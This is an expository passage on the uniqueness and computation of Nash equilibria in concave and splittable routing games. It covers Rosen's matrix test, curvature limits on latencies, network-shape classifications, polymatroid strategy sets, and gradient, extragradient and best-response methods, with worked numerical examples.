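Diagonal strict concavity therefore holds if uᵀGu is positive for every non-zero u at every profile in S. This condition is equivalent to all eigenvalues of G + Gᵀ being positive at every profile in S, where Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped. For two players who each choose one number, it means that G + Gᵀ has positive diagonal entries and a positive determinant.

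In the routing example, link A has latency z, link B has latency 2, and two players send 1 unit each. If they send x and y over A, player 1's cost is x(x + y) + 2(1 − x), so its derivative in x is 2x + y − 2. Player 2's derivative in y is 2y + x − 2. With equal weights, G has rows 2, 1 and 1, 2. Then G + Gᵀ has rows 4, 2 and 2, 4 and determinant 12, so (2/3, 2/3) is the only equilibrium. For the two haulage firms, every entry is twice as large, so (4, 4) is the only equilibrium.

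Unequal weights help when players affect each other unequally. Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, and the costs are x² + 6xy for player 1 and y² for player 2. With equal weights, G has rows 2, 6 and 0, 2, and the determinant of G + Gᵀ is 16 − 36 = −20, so the test fails. Weights 1 and 3 multiply the second row of G by 3. G + Gᵀ then has rows 4, 6 and 6, 12, and its determinant is 12, so the test passes and the equilibrium (0, 0) is unique.

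A game that fails Rosen's condition for all weights may still have only one equilibrium. Suppose the costs are x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy. G has rows (2, 3) and (3, 2), and no weights make it pass. If x and y can lie between −1 and 1, there are three equilibria, (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If they must lie between 0 and 1, each player's best choice is 0 whatever the other does, so (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. G is the same in both games, so checking it can't detect the effect of the strategy sets.

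### Uniqueness under a shared limit

The proof above does not work under a coupled constraint, because an equilibrium there need not satisfy the variational inequality. A normalised equilibrium for weights r does satisfy Fᵣ(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in S, so the same argument shows that there is only one normalised equilibrium for r if the condition holds with r. The condition must hold for r itself, so we can no longer choose other weights to make the test work.

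In the earlier example, two users share a capacity of 1 and have payoffs −½(xᵢ − 1)². Their weighted marginal costs are r₁(x₁ − 1) and r₂(x₂ − 1), so G has r₁ and r₂ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it passes the test for all positive weights. Each ratio of weights therefore gives exactly one normalised equilibrium, even though every split of the whole capacity is an equilibrium. The test removes this ambiguity only if there is already a reason to choose particular weights.

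### The matrix test in routing

In a splittable routing game, each player's cost is a sum over links. G therefore separates into one block per link, with a row and a column for each player. G passes the test if every block passes it with the same weights.

Suppose a link has latency c and load s, and player i sends zᵢ over it. Player i's marginal cost is c(s) + zᵢc′(s). If player j adds traffic, this rises at the rate c′(s) + zᵢc″(s), plus another c′(s) if j is player i. For a straight-line latency with slope α, the link's block of G has 2α on the diagonal and α elsewhere, so the link contributes α times the sum of the uᵢ² plus α times the square of their sum to uᵀGu. If α is positive, this contribution is positive unless every uᵢ is zero. Positive slopes on all links therefore guarantee a unique equilibrium on any network, with any number of players.

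Orda and colleagues worked out two cases with two players and steeper latencies. With polynomial latencies and equal weights, the test holds up to degree 7 and fails from degree 8. With the queueing latency 1/(C − z), whether the test holds depends on how busy the links can get.

To see why, let C = 1. If player 1 sends 0.9 and player 2 sends nothing, the unweighted block is 1,000 times the matrix with rows 2, 1.9 and 0.1, 0.2. This block passes the test only if player 2's weight is at least about three times player 1's. If player 2 sends 0.9 and player 1 sends nothing, player 1's weight must be at least about three times player 2's. No weights satisfy both requirements. But if the two demands total less than the capacity of every link, suitable weights exist, since each player's weight can be the other player's demand. The test is therefore useful for this latency mainly on lightly loaded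 networks.

Road traffic models often set a link's latency to a power of its load plus a constant. Altman, Başar and colleagues (2002), in *Competitive Routing in Networks With Polynomial Costs*, considered latencies azᵖ + b, where z is the load and a, b and p are positive and may differ between links. Their calculation shows that the equilibrium is unique on any network if every p is below 3 + 4/(n − 1), where n is the number of players. The printed theorem has the smaller bound (3n − 1)/(n − 1), but the last line of the proof gives (3n + 1)/(n − 1), which equals 3 + 4/(n − 1).

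The paper also identifies a case where the unique equilibrium is the best outcome for the players as a group. Suppose all players share an origin and a destination, and every link has latency azᵖ, with the same p and no constant term. Split the optimal traffic so that each player's fraction θ of the traffic is the same on every link. The player's marginal cost on a link is then azᵖ(1 + pθ), and the group's is azᵖ(1 + p). The ratio of the two is the same on every link, so the routes with the lowest marginal cost for the group also have the lowest marginal cost for each player.

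### How sharply a latency may curve

In July 2026 Harks found exactly which latencies guarantee uniqueness for a given number of players. The latency c must meet the existence test from "Proving that a routing game has an equilibrium", its derivatives must satisfy

z·c″(z) ≤ γ·c′(z) at every load z, where γ = 2 + 4/(n − 1),

and c(z) + z·c′(z) must be strictly increasing.

The first inequality comes from the link's block of the matrix, with equal weights. Let s be the load, zᵢ player i's traffic, and uᵢ the change in it. Write σ for the sum of the uᵢ, |u|² for the sum of their squares, and z·u for the sum of the products zᵢuᵢ. Then

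uᵀGu = c′(s)(|u|² + σ²) + c″(s)(z·u)σ.

Only the last term can be negative. Suppose c″(s) is positive. We need a lower bound for (z·u)σ. If σ = 0, the term vanishes. Otherwise we can rescale u so that σ = 1. Since the zᵢ are non-negative and add up to s, z·u is at least s times the smallest uᵢ. If the smallest uᵢ is non-negative, so is the last term, which leaves the case where the smallest uᵢ is −r, with r > 0.

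The other n − 1 changes add up to 1 + r, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Hence

|u|² + 1 ≥ r² + (1 + r)²/(n − 1) + 1 = γr + n(r − 1)²/(n − 1) ≥ γr.

So r is at most (|u|² + 1)/γ, and (z·u)σ is at least −(s/γ)(|u|² + σ²). Putting this into the formula gives

uᵀGu ≥ (|u|² + σ²)·(c′(s) − s·c″(s)/γ),

which is non-negative when s·c″(s) ≤ γ·c′(s). If c″(s) is negative, a similar bound leaves (|u|² + σ²)·(2c′(s) + s·c″(s))/2, which the existence test already makes non-negative.

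The bound is tight when one player has all the traffic on a link and moves some of it away while the others add theirs. Take three players and c(z) = z⁶ at load 1, so that c′ = 6 and c″ = 30. Let z = (1, 0, 0) and u = (−1, 1, 1). Then |u|² + σ² = 4 and z·u = −1, so uᵀGu = 24 − 30 = −6. Player 1's marginal cost rises at the rate 30 as it withdraws, because the others add more traffic than it removes and it still carries nearly all of the load. This gives player 1 a reason to withdraw faster.

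For c(z) = zᵈ, the ratio z·c″/c′ is d − 1, so the condition is d ≤ 3 + 4/(n − 1). The same bound on the degree works for polynomials with non-negative coefficients, because each term then meets the condition separately.

| Players | Limit γ on z·c″/c′ | Highest safe degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Any number | 2 | 3 |

The equilibrium is therefore unique for the standard road formula of degree 4 with up to five players. When d equals 3 + 4/(n − 1) exactly, as for z⁷ with two players, uᵀGu can be zero, so the matrix test narrowly fails, but Harks shows that the equilibrium is still unique. uᵀGu is zero only if one player has all the traffic while every other player's traffic is changing. On a straight path between two profiles, this can happen only at an end, since otherwise someone's traffic would be negative just before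 or after. The integral over the path is therefore still positive.

The requirement that c(z) + z·c′(z) be strictly increasing excludes constant latencies, for example. If two parallel links both have latency 1, every way of splitting the traffic is an equilibrium.

The proof uses the curvature condition only at loads that can occur in the game, so it still works for latencies that become too steep at higher loads.

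| Latency | z·c″/c′ | Two players | Three players | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αz + β, with α > 0 | 0 | All loads | All loads | All loads |
| log(1 + z) | −z/(1 + z) | All loads | All loads | All loads |
| eᶻ | z | Loads up to 6 | Loads up to 4 | Loads up to 2 |
| 1/(C − z) | 2z/(C − z) | Up to 75% of C | Up to 67% of C | Up to 50% of C |

For two players and the latency 1/(C − z), the unequal weights that Orda and colleagues used do better than equal weights because they cover total demand up to nearly C.

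### Three towns with several equilibria

A small example shows what can happen beyond the limit. Three towns are joined in a triangle by three roads, each with one lane shared by traffic in both directions. Each of three firms sends 1 unit between a different pair of towns and can use the direct road or go through the third town. Every road has latency c(z) = 8 + z⁸.

Suppose each firm sends a share θ by the detour. Each road then carries 1 − θ from the firm that uses it directly and θ from each of the others, so its load is 1 + θ. A firm's marginal cost is c + (1 − θ)c′ on the direct road and 2(c + θc′) on the detour, with c and c′ taken at load 1 + θ. The detour's marginal cost minus the direct road's is

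c(1 + θ) − (1 − 3θ)·c′(1 + θ).

At θ = 0 this is 9 − 8 = 1, so nobody wants to detour, and θ = 0 is an equilibrium. At θ = 0.1 it is about −0.77, and at θ = 0.3 it is about 11. It equals zero at θ ≈ 0.045 and θ ≈ 0.179, which are also equilibria because each firm's cost is convex in its own split. Each firm's cost is 9 if nobody detours and about 13.8 at θ ≈ 0.179. There, the other two firms' detours slow each firm's direct road and raise its marginal cost enough to make detouring worthwhile.

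For latencies k + zᵈ, the marginal-cost difference falls as θ rises from 0 only if d is above 5, which matches the limit for three players. With d = 6, there are three equilibria of this kind if k is between 5 and about 5.17. With d = 5, there is only one equilibrium, whatever the value of k.

### What the guarantee covers

For a given number of players n and set of latencies, Harks's guarantee is that every game with n players and latencies from that set has exactly one equilibrium, whatever convex compact strategy sets the players have. The guarantee holds if every latency in the set meets the conditions above.

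The converse requires the set of latencies to be closed under scaling and shifting, meaning that if it contains a latency c, it also contains αc + β for every positive α and every real β. If such a set contains a latency that breaks a condition, some game with latencies from the set has several equilibria. A game with steep latencies may still have only one equilibrium.

The closure assumption matters because adding a constant to a latency can move the equilibria but does not affect the curvature condition, which depends only on how the latency changes with load. In the triangle with latencies k + z⁸, there are several equilibria with equal θ only for k from 7 to about 8.84. A set such as the latencies az⁸, which have no constant term, is not closed, so the converse does not apply to it.

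Harks proves the converse with a signed count of equilibria. Each isolated equilibrium normally counts as +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the determinant of G in the directions in which the players can move, and the counts must add up to 1. Harks builds a game from a latency that curves too sharply. One equilibrium of this game counts −1, so there must be others. In the triangle, the equilibria at 0, 0.045 and 0.179 count +1, −1 and +1.

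The limits stay the same if we consider only loop-free networks of one-way links with positive latencies. Harks constructs such a network with three players and latencies of degree six on which the equilibrium is not unique.

### Parallel links and identical players

For some strategy sets, the equilibrium is unique no matter how steep the latencies are. Orda and colleagues proved that a routing game on parallel links has only one equilibrium if each player's marginal cost on a link rises strictly with the player's own traffic and with the total load. Strictly increasing, convex, differentiable latencies meet this condition, even if they differ between players.

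The proof compares two possible equilibria, an old and a new. Let λᵢ be player i's marginal cost on the links it uses. Suppose some links have higher loads in the new equilibrium. A player whose λᵢ has not risen sends no more traffic on any of those links than before, because more traffic at a higher load would have a higher marginal cost. A player whose λᵢ has risen sends at least as much as before on every other link, since otherwise one of them would have a marginal cost below the new λᵢ. Its demand is fixed, so its total on the links with higher loads has not risen either. This contradicts the assumption that those loads rose, so all loads are the same in both equilibria. With equal loads, a player whose λᵢ rose would have to send more traffic in total, and one whose λᵢ fell would have to send less. Fixed demand rules out both, so each player's traffic on every link is unchanged.

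An equilibrium can be unique even when the matrix test fails. Harks shows that the marginal costs can violate the inequality behind the test even on two parallel links. With the queueing latency 1/(C − z), the equilibrium on parallel links is unique whenever total capacity exceeds total demand, no matter how busy the links are.

However, the equilibrium may not be unique when latency functions have kinks. Suppose two players send 1 unit each. Link A has latency z up to load 1 and 1 + 9(z − 1) above it, and link B has latency 1 + z. If player 1 sends x over A and player 2 sends 1 − x over A, both links have load 1. Player 1's marginal cost on A is 1 + x for the last bit of traffic it sends there and 1 + 9x for the next bit, while its marginal cost on B is 3 − x. Player 1 therefore cannot gain by moving traffic to either link if x is at least 0.2. The same argument for player 2 requires 1 −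 x to be at least 0.2, so every x from 0.2 to 0.8 gives an equilibrium.

Orda and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is also unique, on any network, when the players are identical, with the same origin, destination, demand and costs. If one player sent more than another on some link, the difference between their flows would run round a closed loop. The gap between the two players' least marginal costs from the origin would then grow at every step along the loop, which is impossible because the loop ends where it began. So all players have the same flow. The loads then minimise the function for equal players described under "Beckmann's proof", which has only one minimum when latencies are strictly increasing and convex. The firms in the triangle have equal demands but travel between different towns, so this result does not apply to them.

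Orda and colleagues show that players with the same origin, destination and latencies have at most one equilibrium in which every player uses every link, even if their demands differ. So if we solve the equations for equal marginal costs and find that every player sends traffic on every link, then in any other equilibrium at least one player must avoid some link.

### Networks of other shapes

Richman and Shimkin (2007), in *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing with Atomic Users*, determined which networks with one origin and one destination guarantee a unique equilibrium for any players and any latencies of the kind that guarantee uniqueness on parallel links. These are the nearly parallel networks and chains of such networks. A nearly parallel network consists of two hubs joined by any number of routes that share no other junctions, with the origin and the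 destination anywhere on those routes. The bridge network, in which two roads leave the origin, two reach the destination and one crosses between them, is nearly parallel.

For any other shape, Richman and Shimkin construct a game with at least two equilibria. One example has two direct roads (D1 and D2), two roads to a middle town (M1 and M2), and one road from there to the destination (N). Each player has its own latencies, which make all but two routes too slow for that player to consider.

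| Player | Demand | Route in one equilibrium | Cost | Route in the other | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | D2 | 252 | M2, then N | 72 |
| 2 | 4 | M1, then N | 80 | D2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | M2, then N | 48 | D1 | 100 |

Player 1 stays on D2 in the costly equilibrium because the others put 8 units on N, where player 1's latency grows exponentially above a load of 6. Player 1's marginal cost is 84 on D2 and would be about 144 on the other route.

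Players in this example have different latencies on the same road. Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues, in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, gave the first examples of multiple equilibria where all players on a road have the same latency. One example has two players, with demands of about 1,425 and 285, on the bridge network with an extra direct road. Each road's latency is a straight line or a line with one bend. The first player sends about 425 units on the direct road in one equilibrium and 417 in the other, while the second sends about 185 and 190.

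On each road whose latency has a bend, the bend lies between the two equilibrium loads, so the slope differs between the equilibria. Only the latencies and slopes at those two loads matter, so smooth latencies that match them would give the same two equilibria. The example is finely balanced and doesn't show that multiple equilibria are common in practice.

Bhaskar and colleagues found these examples by looking at how traffic would have to change between two equilibria. Suppose one player's traffic changes along a closed loop, and on every road in the loop the total load either changes in the same direction as that player's traffic or stays the same. The player's marginal cost is then higher wherever its traffic rose and lower wherever it fell, so the player would rather move some traffic back. A network shape guarantees uniqueness if every pattern of changes contains such a loop.

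This leads to a full classification of shapes. Players are of the same type if they have the same origin, destination and demand.

| Players | Shapes that guarantee a unique equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Two, with any origins and destinations | Networks that do not contain four junctions with a separate connection between every pair |
| Any number, of two types, with a common origin and destination | Networks built from a single link by repeatedly doubling a link or inserting a junction in one |
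| Any number, of three or more types | Nearly parallel networks, possibly joined to one another at single junctions |

Their example for three types uses the same arrangement of five roads as Richman and Shimkin's, but puts the origin and destination in different places. It needs 200 players and one road that carries over 400 million units.

Both classifications assume one-way links, or a separate load for each direction of a road. If the two directions share a load, fewer networks guarantee a unique equilibrium. The triangle of towns is nearly parallel when its roads are one-way, but it had three equilibria when traffic in both directions shared a lane. *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* uses a three-player game on the same triangle to show that a network with shared loads guarantees uniqueness for three or more players, whatever their origins and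 destinations, only if it has no loop of three or more roads.

### Polymatroid strategy sets

Parallel links belong to a larger family of strategy sets on which steepness does no harm. A player divides a fixed amount over several resources, and for every set T of resources there is a limit ρ(T) on the total the player may put there. For the whole set of resources, the limit equals the player's demand. The limits form a polymatroid if three conditions hold:

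- The limit for the empty set is 0.
- Adding a resource to a set never lowers the limit.
- Adding a resource to a larger set raises the limit by no more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the larger one.

The strategies that use up the whole demand form the polymatroid's base polytope.

On parallel links without individual limits, ρ(T) equals the player's demand for every non-empty set T of links. *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* also describes players who store goods from several areas, each of which only certain depots can serve. Suppose a player has 3 units in an area that depots A and B can serve, and 2 units in an area that B and C can serve. Then ρ is 3 for A alone, 2 for C alone, and 5 for B alone or for any two or more depots. The player can divide the 5 units among the depots in any way that puts at most 3 in A and at most 2 in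 C.

In November 2026 Harks proved that a game has a unique equilibrium if every player's strategy set is the base polytope of a polymatroid and every latency is strictly increasing, convex and continuously differentiable. The polymatroids and latencies may differ between players. The earlier paper had proved uniqueness for many polymatroids but left the general case open.

The proof relies on exchanging traffic between resources. Suppose a player has two strategies, xᵢ and yᵢ, and xᵢ puts less total traffic on some set T of resources than yᵢ does. Then, starting from xᵢ, the player can shift a little traffic from resources outside T, where xᵢ puts more than yᵢ, to resources in T, where xᵢ puts less. The player can also make the reverse shift starting from yᵢ.

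Suppose x and y are different equilibria, and let T be the resources with a lower load in x than in y. Some player puts less on T in x than in y. That player can shift traffic towards resources where the player's marginal cost is lower in x than in y, and away from resources where it is higher. Because x and y are equilibria, this shift cannot lower the player's cost at x, and the reverse shift cannot lower it at y. Comparing the marginal costs shows that these cannot both be true. If all the loads are equal in x and y, the same argument works with T as the resources on which some player sends less in x than in y.

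In the triangle, a firm that detours takes one unit off one road and adds a unit to each of two others. The total over all roads is not fixed, so the firm's strategies do not form a polymatroid's base polytope. The earlier paper shows that uniqueness can fail without this kind of structure when players divide their demand over allowed sets of resources. If there are at least three players, and none of their families of allowed sets has the exchange structure of a matroid (the version of a polymatroid for choosing sets), relabelling the resources can produce a game with several equilibria. The relabelling changes which resources different players share, so this does not show that every such game has several equilibria.

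### Which test to try first

The quickest way to test for uniqueness in a splittable routing game is usually to check the shape of the strategy sets. The only calculation needed is to confirm that the latencies are strictly increasing, convex and differentiable.

1. Check whether every player chooses among parallel links or from another polymatroid's base polytope. If so, the equilibrium is unique.
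2. Check whether the players are identical, with the same origin, destination, demand and costs.
3. Find the largest value of z·c″/c′ at any load that can occur on each link, and compare it with 2 + 4/(n − 1). Check as well that c + z·c′ is strictly increasing. For polynomials with non-negative coefficients, the degree is enough.
4. If a latency is too steep, compare the network with the shapes in the classification, after making sure that opposite directions of a road do not share a load.
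5. Try the matrix test with unequal weights, using only the profiles that the players can actually reach.

For games outside routing, the matrix test is the natural one to try first. If the players share a constraint, it can show only that the normalised equilibrium for the chosen weights is unique, and the game may still have other equilibria.

If all these tests fail, we can look for a second equilibrium. When players are alike up to relabelling, as in the triangle, we can look for equilibria in which they all choose the same split, which reduces the problem to one equation. A second solution proves that the equilibrium is not unique, but finding only one does not prove uniqueness, because there may be other equilibria in which the players choose different splits.

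## Computing the equilibrium and checking the answer

Rosen's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but provides no way to find it. The proof uses compactness to extract a convergent subsequence of approximate fixed points, but gives no rule for choosing that subsequence. Repeatedly applying the best-response map can also fail, because it can cycle forever, as it did when the payoffs were xy and −xy.

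Which method works depends on how the players' marginal costs interact. It makes sense to check first whether the model is one of the games that are easiest to solve, and to try other methods only if it is not.

### Look for a potential

Some games have a potential, a single function whose derivative with respect to each player's choice equals that player's marginal cost. If the potential is convex and no player's available choices depend on what the others choose, the equilibria are exactly the minima of the potential, and ordinary optimisation software can find them.

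In the two-link routing game, link A has latency equal to its load, link B has latency 2, and two players send 1 unit each. If they send x and y over A, the derivatives of their costs with respect to their own flows on A are 2x + y − 2 and 2y + x − 2. These are the partial derivatives of x² + y² + xy − 2x − 2y, which is convex and has its minimum at the equilibrium, (2/3, 2/3).

A smooth game with separate strategy sets has such a potential if player i's marginal cost responds to player j's choice at the same rate as player j's responds to player i's. On a link with latency c, where the players send zᵢ and zⱼ, these rates are c′ + zᵢc″ and c′ + zⱼc″. They are equal for all amounts of traffic only if c″ = 0, which means the latency is a straight line. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses found the potential for straight-line latencies that are the same for all players, so a quadratic program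 computes the equilibrium on any network in this case.

The equilibrium is also easy to compute when the players are identical, because the equilibrium loads minimise a convex function. In *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions*, Bhaskar and Lolakapuri (2018) wrote that these were the only two cases with known efficient algorithms and that most applications fit neither.

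A potential also ensures that players who take turns making best responses can't cycle, because each response lowers the potential. In the two-link game, if player 2 starts with nothing on A, the players successively put 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875 on A, approaching 2/3 from both sides.

### Rosen's adjustment process

If the game has no potential, we can use the process by which Rosen modelled players who are out of equilibrium. Each player continuously changes their choice in the direction that lowers their own cost fastest, at a speed equal to the slope of that cost times a positive weight rᵢ. A player who reaches the edge of the strategy set moves along it. *Multi-market Oligopoly of Equal Capacity* (2020) treats this process as a myopic learning rule, since the players react only to the current slope and do not anticipate one another's changes.

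If both players in the two-link game have weight 1 and start by sending nothing over A, the amount x that each sends over A satisfies dx/dt = 2 − 3x. The solution is x = (2/3)(1 − e⁻³ᵗ), which tends to the equilibrium value 2/3.

The process converges in general under diagonal strict concavity, the uniqueness condition from the previous section. Let x* be the equilibrium and Fᵣ the weighted pseudogradient. In the interior of the strategy sets, the squared distance from x to x* falls at the rate

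2Fᵣ(x)·(x − x*) ≥ 2(Fᵣ(x) − Fᵣ(x*))·(x − x*) > 0.

The first inequality holds because x* solves the variational inequality, and the second is Rosen's condition. At the edge of the set, the players drop the part of the move that points outwards, which can only bring them closer to x*. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) notes that Arrow and Hurwicz analysed similar systems in 1960. By the same argument, when the players share a constraint, the process leads to the normalised equilibrium for the weights r.

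The weights can affect whether the players move toward the equilibrium. Suppose the costs are x² + 6xy and y², and the players are at (0.5, −0.5). With equal weights, x rises at speed 2 and y at speed 1, so the players move away from the equilibrium at (0, 0). With weights 1 and 3, y rises at speed 3 instead, and they move closer to it.

We can also leave the speeds equal and weight the distance instead. At the same point, x² + 3y² falls even though x² + y² rises. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) develops this idea into a certificate that gradient steps approach the equilibrium. The certificate uses only a summary of how strongly each player's marginal cost depends on their own choice and on the others' choices.

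If two players each choose one number and the effects of their choices on marginal costs are constant, suitable weights exist exactly when the product of the two own effects is positive and exceeds the product of the two cross effects. The example has suitable weights because 2 × 2 = 4 is more than 6 × 0 = 0. For the costs x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy, no weights passed the matrix test because 2 × 2 = 4 is less than 3 × 3 = 9.

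### Taking finite steps

A computer has to replace the continuous process with discrete steps, which it can do by repeatedly applying the map T(x) = P(x − γF(x)) from the gradient proof, where γ is the step size. *Structural Solutions For Additively Coupled Sum Constrained Games* (2010) calls this gradient play. In the two-link game with γ = 0.25, it gives the following.

| Step | Each player's traffic on A | What each could still save by moving alone |
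|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.0039 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.0002 |

The distance to 2/3 shrinks by a factor of 4 at each step.

The usual convergence condition has two parts. The game must be strongly monotone, meaning that (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ μ|x − y|² for some positive μ, and F must not change too quickly, so that |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for some L. Take two profiles, and let u be the difference between them and v the difference between their pseudogradients. After a step the difference is u − γv, and projection never increases a distance. The new squared distance is therefore at most

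|u|² − 2γ(v·u) + γ²|v|² ≤ (1 − 2γμ + γ²L²)|u|².

If γ is below 2μ/L², the factor in brackets is less than 1, so each step reduces the profile's distance to the equilibrium by at least a fixed proportion.

In the two-link game μ = 1 and L = 3, which guarantees convergence for steps below 2/9. The step of 0.25 is larger but still works because the game has a convex potential, in which case any step below 2/L = 2/3 is enough. With γ = 0.7 the method fails. Starting from 0, both players move to 1, then to 0.3, and then alternate between those two values forever.

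If μ and L are unknown, we should halve the step whenever a move is longer than the one before, because the moves always get shorter when the step is below 2μ/L².

Gradient steps can converge without strong monotonicity. A game is co-coercive if v·u ≥ β|v|² for some positive β, and the steps then converge to an equilibrium whenever γ is below 2β. The game in which two players each try to match the other's number is co-coercive with β = 1/4, even though it has many equilibria. From (0, 1), steps with γ = 0.1 lead to (0.2, 0.8), then (0.32, 0.68), and approach (0.5, 0.5). A different starting point can lead to a different equilibrium.

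*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) places co-coercive games between monotone and strongly monotone ones. It notes that an earlier convergence proof for noisy gradients in these games assumed that the noise vanishes as the players approach equilibrium, which may not hold for measured data.

Sometimes players can't calculate a gradient and see only the cost of the choices they make. They can still estimate the gradient by trying slightly different choices. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) gives such a method for players with shared linear constraints. After t rounds, the error bound shrinks roughly as 1/t^(1/4) if each player observes one cost per round, and as 1/t^(1/2) if each observes two. To make the bound ten times smaller, the players need about 10,000 times as many rounds in the first case and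 100 times as many in the second.

### Best responses, all at once or damped

Best responses need no step size, but they can overshoot when several players respond at the same time. Suppose four players with 0.5 units each use the two links. If the other three send s in total over A, a player's best response is to send 1 − s/2 over A, up to the limit of 0.5. At equilibrium, each player sends 0.4 over A. If all four start at 0.25, A is lightly used, so each moves to 0.5. A is then too crowded, so each moves back to 0.25, and the cycle repeats forever.

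When each player chooses one number, simultaneous best responses converge if every player's marginal cost depends more strongly on their own choice than on all the others' choices combined. In the two-link game, the effect of a player's own choice is 2 and the effect of each other player's choice is 1, so the condition holds for two players and fails for three or more. *Structural Solutions For Additively Coupled Sum Constrained Games* reports that Gabay and Moulin gave a convergence condition for best responses in games of this type.

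In the four-player game, the process converges if each player moves only part of the way to the best response. Moving halfway gives successive amounts of 0.25, 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398. Berridge and Krawczyk call this the relaxation algorithm. Their version moves towards the profile that maximises Rosen's sum over the whole allowed set, so it also works with shared constraints, where it searches for a normalised equilibrium.

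Their convergence theorem requires the proportion moved to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the proportions add up to infinity. It also requires Rosen's sum to have a single maximiser that varies continuously with the current profile. In their experiments, a constant proportion of one half usually converged quickly.

They also tried choosing the proportion of the way players move toward their best responses at each step, to make the remaining gains as small as possible. In one example, seven such steps from (10, 5) brought both players within 0.01 of the equilibrium at (0, 0). After seven steps, moving halfway each time leaves them about 0.19 away, while undamped best responses get them within about 0.012, so damping is worthwhile only when the players overshoot.

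### When gradient steps spiral outwards

Suppose player 1 chooses x at cost xy and player 2 chooses y at cost −xy. This game is monotone but not strongly monotone. The pseudogradient (y, −x) is always at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium (0, 0), so Rosen's continuous process circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. Finite steps move the players away from it. With step size γ = 0.5, they go from (0.4, 0) to (0.4, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.55), and each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + γ² = 1.25.

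The extragradient method fixes this by taking a trial step, calculating the pseudogradient there, and using it to take the real step from the original point. From (0.4, 0), the trial step leads to (0.4, 0.2), where the pseudogradient is (0.2, −0.4), so the real step leads to (0.3, 0.2). The next real step leads to (0.125, 0.3). Each step now multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − γ² + γ⁴ ≈ 0.81. The method converges in every monotone game for step sizes below 1/L.

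Each extragradient step needs two gradient calculations. The optimistic gradient method avoids the second by reusing the gradient from the previous step. It subtracts 2γ times the current gradient and adds back γ times the previous one.

Another fix is to average the profiles the players visit. In the continuous version of the example, the average over each full circle is (0, 0), although the players never reach that point. *Fast Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Monotone Games* (2025) proves its guarantee for a weighted average of the visited profiles. The method's step size after k rounds is proportional to 1/(k + 1)ᵃ, where a is between 1/2 and 1.

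An analyst who only wants to find the equilibrium can use the average profile, but if the method describes what players do each day, it matters whether their actual choices converge. According to *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), the error of extragradient's final profile after T steps shrinks as 1/√T, while the error of its average shrinks as 1/T. After 10,000 steps, these errors are 1/100 and 1/10,000, up to constants. Accelerated versions of extragradient narrow the gap.

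### Frank–Wolfe dynamics and steep latencies

Projecting onto the set of flows can be slow on a large network, but finding a lowest-cost route is fast, so Frank–Wolfe dynamics replace the projection with route finding. Each player keeps shifting traffic towards the allocation that would cost least if all marginal costs stayed at their current values. This is not a best response, because the player ignores how their own move changes the marginal costs.

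The target can jump from one route to another when their marginal costs cross. The regularised version smooths out these jumps by adding a penalty to the cost that the target minimises. The penalty is η/2 times the sum of the squares of the player's traffic on each route, where η is a small positive number. It also moves the resting point slightly. In the two-link game each player ends up with (2 + η)/(3 + 2η) on A, which is about 0.639 for η = 0.3 and tends to 2/3 as η shrinks to 0.

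In July 2026 Harks determined when these dynamics are stable, meaning that the players reach the resting point from any starting profile. For a set of latencies closed under scaling and shifting, the regularised dynamics are stable in every n-player game with latencies from the set, for every η, exactly when all the latencies in the set satisfy the curvature condition from the uniqueness test for n players. The condition makes the pseudogradient monotone, so extragradient also converges in these games.

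Harks gives an unstable example with latencies of degree 6, one above the safe limit. Three players share three links, each with latency z⁶/6 plus a constant of about 0.82. Each player sends 0.98 units over their own link and 0.01 over each of the other two. A player who detours takes traffic off their own link and adds the same amount to each of the other two.

Suppose each of the three players moves a small amount t of traffic from their own link to the detour over the other two. Each link loses t from its own player and gains t from each of the others, so its load rises by t. A player's marginal cost rises by 4.9t on their own link but by only 4.1t on the other two combined, so detouring becomes more attractive the more they all do it. With η = 0.03, the detours grow like e^(7.9·time) until they approach the limits on the players' choices.

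Harks proves that, on parallel links, a resting point at which every player uses every link is locally stable, however steep the latency functions are. Players who start close enough to such a point converge to it.

### Why no fast method is known for every game

Finding even an approximate equilibrium of a concave game is PPAD-complete. Papadimitriou and colleagues show that the problem stays this hard when every player picks a point from a box and has a strongly concave payoff given by a polynomial of constant degree.

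A construction shows why strong concavity doesn't make equilibria easier to compute. Let f be a polynomial map from a box to itself. For each coordinate i, one player picks xᵢ at cost (xᵢ − yᵢ)² and another picks yᵢ at cost (yᵢ − fᵢ(x))². Each cost is a parabola in the player's own choice, but in equilibrium x = y = f(x), so computing an equilibrium also gives a fixed point of f. Papadimitriou and colleagues prove that approximate fixed points are hard to compute even for polynomial maps of constant degree, and use this to show that equilibria of concave games are hard to compute.

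The difficulty comes from the interaction between players. Strong concavity only restricts how each player's payoff depends on that player's own choice, while strong monotonicity also limits the interaction. The hardness result is therefore consistent with the guarantees for gradient steps in strongly monotone games.

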